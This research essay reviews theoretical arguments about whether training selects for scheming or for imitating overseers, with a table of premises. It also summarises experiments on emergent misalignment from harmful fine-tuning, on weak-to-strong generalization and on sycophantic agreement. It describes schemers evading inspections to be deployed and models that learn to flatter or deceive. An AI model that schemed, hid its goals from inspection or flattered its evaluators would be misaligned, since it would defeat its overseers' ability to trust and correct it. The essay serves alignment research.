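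Developers also select among finished models. Suppose 80 per cent of training runs produce an imitator and 20 per cent produce a model that follows the intended policy. If a test rejects 90 per cent of the imitators and none of the others, about 71 per cent of the models that pass follow the intended policy. Such a test has to include cases where the two policies give different answers and the developers can tell which is right. Mallen warns that schemers are less likely than other misaligned models to fail inspections, because they are trying to be deployed.

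Mallen accepts that the model would help little if motivations depended heavily on each step of training. The model also leaves out an AI's own reflection on its goals, which Mallen has since said might be the main cause of the AI's motivations. Neither a loss gap nor an implicit bias measured in training would then be enough to predict which goals the AI ends up pursuing.

The table lists what each argument needs and which premise still lacks support. None of the arguments requires the intended policy to be unreachable.

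| Argument | Claim it needs | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: predictable label errors favour imitation | Loss gap | The errors remain in the data, and training can learn to predict them |
| Christiano: imitation reuses a predictor of people | Preference among ties | Gradient descent favours the policy that needs less new machinery, and honest answering does need more |
| Hubinger, high path dependence: deception resolves imperfect proxies | Temporary loss gap, then an early lead that persists | The model understands its training before its proxies are accurate, and nothing later removes the deceptive goal |
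| Hubinger, low path dependence: deceptive models have simpler goals | Preference among ties | Gradient descent responds strongly enough to the bits saved |
| Carlsmith: a long-term goal arises and later motivates scheming | Early lead that persists | Training produces such a goal and does not remove it before the model understands its training |
| Carlsmith: the nearest goal with maximum reward is a schemer's | Temporary loss gap, then an early lead that persists | A schemer's goal is nearer than an honest one, and small improvements lead to it |
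| Strict counting argument: more goals lead to scheming | Preference among ties | Training selects kinds of model roughly in proportion to the number of goals |
| Belrose and Pope: scheming is very unlikely | Preference against schemers | The biases that help networks generalise also work against scheming |
| Wheaton: good goals form before the model understands its training | Early lead that persists | The goals are accurate enough, and label errors or regularisation do not displace them |
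| Mallen: flawed rewards favour unintended motivations | Loss gap, measured in reward | The model tries the behaviour that earns more |
| Mallen: a model may never find a behaviour that pays better | Early lead that persists | The behaviour stays too rare for training to reinforce it |

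## What experiments on language models show about selection

Training can end at one solution for several reasons, and an experiment on selection has to separate them. A good test would do five things:

1. Confirm that both solutions reach the same training loss. Otherwise a loss gap may explain the result.
2. Train for long enough to learn either solution, then continue to see whether the winner lasts.
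3. Repeat the run with many seeds. If two runs out of two end at the same solution, its selection probability could still be as low as 22 per cent, since at that value both runs would end there about one time in 20. With ten out of ten, the corresponding figure is 74 per cent.
4. Start some runs from each solution. If every run stays where it began, early learning decides the outcome. If they all move to the same solution, training favours it whatever came first.
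5. Measure behaviour on inputs where the two solutions disagree.

None of the experiments below does all five, and the ones that come closest are about harmful advice, not honesty.

### Narrow and general misalignment

A chat model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one field often starts to give harmful answers in others, which is called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to talk about harming people. At least two policies fit this kind of training data. The narrow policy gives harmful answers only in the field the data covers, and the general policy gives them in every field.

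Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared narrow and general misalignment directly. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, and it became generally misaligned. Adding good advice from other fields did not produce a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise aligned. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with much less than that it hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

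They obtained the narrow policy by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. During training, they compared the new model's probabilities for each next word with the original model's, using questions from fields other than medicine. The quantity to minimise was

loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other topics,

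where β sets the strength of the penalty. A model can keep this total low by changing its medical answers and leaving the rest alone.

| Training data and penalty | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

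A weak penalty could give a false impression of success. Some models trained with one gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general policy, but too weakly for it to affect their answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the changes did not make the models generally misaligned, and the researchers used those models for their comparisons.

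### Why training preferred the general policy

Soligo and colleagues kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained narrow and general versions of three kinds of add-on. The smallest was a single list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and the other two were small sets of extra weights.

To measure efficiency, they scaled each add-on up and down and recorded the training loss at each size. The narrow versions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general versions'.

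To measure stability, they replaced the add-on's parameters x with

√(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. With ε = 0.1, this keeps 99.5 per cent of x and adds a tenth of y. At every noise level they tried, the loss rose more for the narrow version than for the general one.

They also started training from the narrow solution without the KL penalty, and the model moved back to the general solution. When they added the penalty to a model that was already generally misaligned, it eventually became only narrowly misaligned. The starting point did not determine the outcome in either case, so an early lead for the narrow policy would probably not have lasted.

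But the general solution had a lower training loss, so gradient descent could move towards it without any implicit bias. The experiment shows that a difference in loss can move a language model away from the solution it learned first. It does not show which solution training would have reached if the losses had been equal, although the differences in efficiency and stability suggest that the general one might still have had an advantage. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point that fits the data, and the norm of an add-on roughly measures how far the model has moved.

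It may seem odd that a model trained only on medical questions should fit them better by also being harmful elsewhere. One possible reason is that the narrow policy has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Suppose the narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognises the question, but 0.001 on the 5 per cent of questions it misses. Its average loss is 0.45. A general model that always gives the training answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. The general model wins even though it gives the training answer a lower probability on 95 per cent of the questions. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that this is the cause. A capable model should rarely fail to notice that a question is about medicine.)

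In a November 2025 talk about the work, Soligo and colleagues said that their measures lacked a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures could predict how a new model would generalise. They also suggested that the general policy is easy to learn because of something in pre-training. They found that the general version changes the model's predictions on pre-training text more than a narrow version of the same norm does, but they ran no pre-training experiments.

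### Looking for other solutions

A different training method might produce a solution that fits the data equally well without causing general misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps throughout the run. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. In some runs the learning rate fell smoothly, in others it fell and restarted, and in others it rose and fell repeatedly.

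They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On a set of 24 questions, the largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100, which seems to have been mostly noise. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, it was between 1.5 and about 4 points. Runs with a lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores.

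Zhang and colleagues therefore found no sign of a better-aligned solution with an equally low loss. Their comparison could easily have missed the narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found, because that solution has a higher loss than the general one. They also used only one model and one dataset, and they note that different schedules may have led to the same solution or to different solutions that are all misaligned.

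The general policy may not be a single policy either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

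They also disputed a claim by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets learn nearly the same "misalignment direction", meaning the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity between those learned from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

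"General misalignment" therefore covers a range of policies that generalise to different degrees. To measure its selection probability, researchers would have to specify which test questions count and how often a model must answer them badly.

### Which policy comes first

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and saved copies during training, so their experiments show the order of learning. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate emergent misalignment from the ordinary damage that fine-tuning can do.

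With both seeds, two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned than their copies, and three more did so with only one seed. Two seeds are too few to say much about any one model. A model with a 70 per cent chance of becoming misaligned in each run would do so in both runs 49 per cent of the time, in just one run 42 per cent of the time, and in neither 9 per cent of the time.

In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the narrow task of writing insecure code by the last saved copy without significant misalignment. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached this point after 8 of 40 steps. Predicting the end of that run from what the model learned first would have wrongly suggested a model that had learned only the narrow task. The model still kept the narrow skill, because a generally misaligned model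 also writes insecure code.

The order was less clear when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, typically after learning only about 39 per cent of the task, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because the training data overlapped with their test questions, many of which were about harm and safety. The same pair of policies can therefore appear one after the other or together, depending on the data.

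### A history effect that came from answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a model's training history affects what it learns later. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again.

Rao and colleagues at first seemed to find strong path dependence. About 40 examples of safe advice realigned the misaligned model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the realigned model again.

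The original result depended on a superficial difference between the two datasets, though it looked as if later training could not remove what the model had learned earlier. A test of honest answering could go wrong in the same way. For example, if the honest answers were longer or more cautious than the imitated ones, the model might learn that style and the experimenter might mistake it for honesty.

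### Copying a weaker supervisor's mistakes

In the best-known experiments on imitation, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023) used a small language model in place of a human overseer. They trained the small model on a task, then used its answers, including the wrong ones, as labels for a larger model. They tested whether the larger model would copy the mistakes or do the task better than its supervisor.

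They reported the "performance gap recovered":

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also score 60 per cent, and so would recover none of the gap.

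The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of it. This exception is worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student must have repeated at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

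Imitation has a lower training loss than the intended behaviour here, because the labels contain the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would recover none of the gap. These experiments therefore test how far a student gets towards imitation before training ends, rather than how training selects between behaviours with equal loss. This makes them relevant to Christiano's argument about predictable label errors.

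When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the preference task and 15 more on the language tasks. But finding that moment required correct labels, which overseers would not have. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on questions outside the training data lost 10 of those 15 points.

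The students seem to have learned the intended task first and the supervisor's mistakes later, which is the opposite of the order that many alignment arguments assume. The intended task then lost part of its early lead. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, also found that students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The group describes the data as favouring the supervisor's rules and the student's prior as favouring the truth.

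### Later work on copied mistakes

Newer studies mostly support this picture, though several of them are theoretical. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small image network trained on labels from a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrected the wrong labels early in training, but its accuracy could fall if training went on too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a model in which a student gains most from a moderate number of the supervisor's labels, and the gain can similarly collapse if there are too many.

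In experiments on mathematics problems, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong language models, the students, overfitted to their supervisors' wrong answers. Removing those answers could leave a poorer set of questions, which made the students worse at hard problems. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports better results from filtering. Its method uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which labels are correct, and students trained on those labels do nearly as well as students trained on the true labels. Filtering changes the loss gap because it removes many of the examples that reward imitation.

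Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why a student might improve and then stall. Let d be the distance between the student's parameters and the correct ones. In their model, once pre-training has brought the student close enough, the pull of the average gradient towards the correct parameters, multiplied by d, is at least

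μd² − φd.

Here μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and φ is an upper limit on how much the supervisor's mistakes can disturb the gradient. The expression is positive only when d is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 2 and φ = 0.2, the student is sure to move closer to the truth until d falls to 0.1. Below that, the mistakes may cancel the pull.

Without pre-training, the student in this model learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pre-training of real language models. Only students from later in pre-training beat their supervisors. This agrees with the earlier point that a barrier for random starting weights may not apply to a trained model.

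The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a linear student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also construct two situations that can't be told apart without correct labels, although the student does better than a given supervisor in one and worse in the other.

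Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of the errors made by their weaker supervisor models, and that students generally did better when the errors were harder to imitate. OpenAI warned that human errors may be easier for future models to copy than weaker models' errors are for today's models. A large language model can probably represent human mistakes very well because its training text contains so many of them, while a small model's mistakes may be harder to predict. If human errors are easier to copy, these experiments understate how likely imitation would be with human overseers.

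### Honest answering against imitation

Very little of this work directly compares honest answering with imitation of overseers. The experiments on harmful advice compare two policies that are both bad. The weak-to-strong experiments include imitation, but imitation has a lower loss than the intended policy, and the supervisor is another model, whose mistakes may be unlike a person's.

A small experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. A model was shown one-digit addition problems with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. If s is equally likely to take any value in that range, honesty and flattery earn the same average reward when the user is wrong.

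The model tended strongly to agree before training. Its false-positive rate (how often it accepted wrong answers) was 47.4 per cent before training and 47.9 per cent after ordinary training. With no clear difference in reward, the rate barely changed.

Harris and colleagues then stated in each prompt how easily the evaluator was swayed, and tested the model with a description of an evaluator who could not be swayed. The average false-positive rate fell to 21.6 per cent, but the result depended heavily on the seed. Six of nine runs learned to follow the description, and three kept the original behaviour. With so few runs, the true chance that a run learns to follow the description could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent.

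Even the six successful runs do not show that the model was answering honestly rather than imitating. A strict evaluator rewards correct answers, so a model that gives whatever answers the evaluator in the prompt would reward will also answer correctly. A test that distinguishes the two would need an evaluator who is strict but mistaken, like the person who watches the rigged video of the diamond.

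Friedl (2026) proves in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The proof does not establish how often such training would produce an honest agent, which could be in 99 per cent of runs or in 1 per cent.

A direct test could borrow from Soligo and colleagues. Experimenters would stage situations in which they know the truth but the overseers are fooled. They would train one set of models to report the truth in those situations and another to report what the overseers believe. They would then continue training both sets, with many seeds, only on questions the overseers answer correctly, and check whether the two policies have equal loss. Finally, they would test the models in new staged situations and count how many in each set had switched to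 the other policy.
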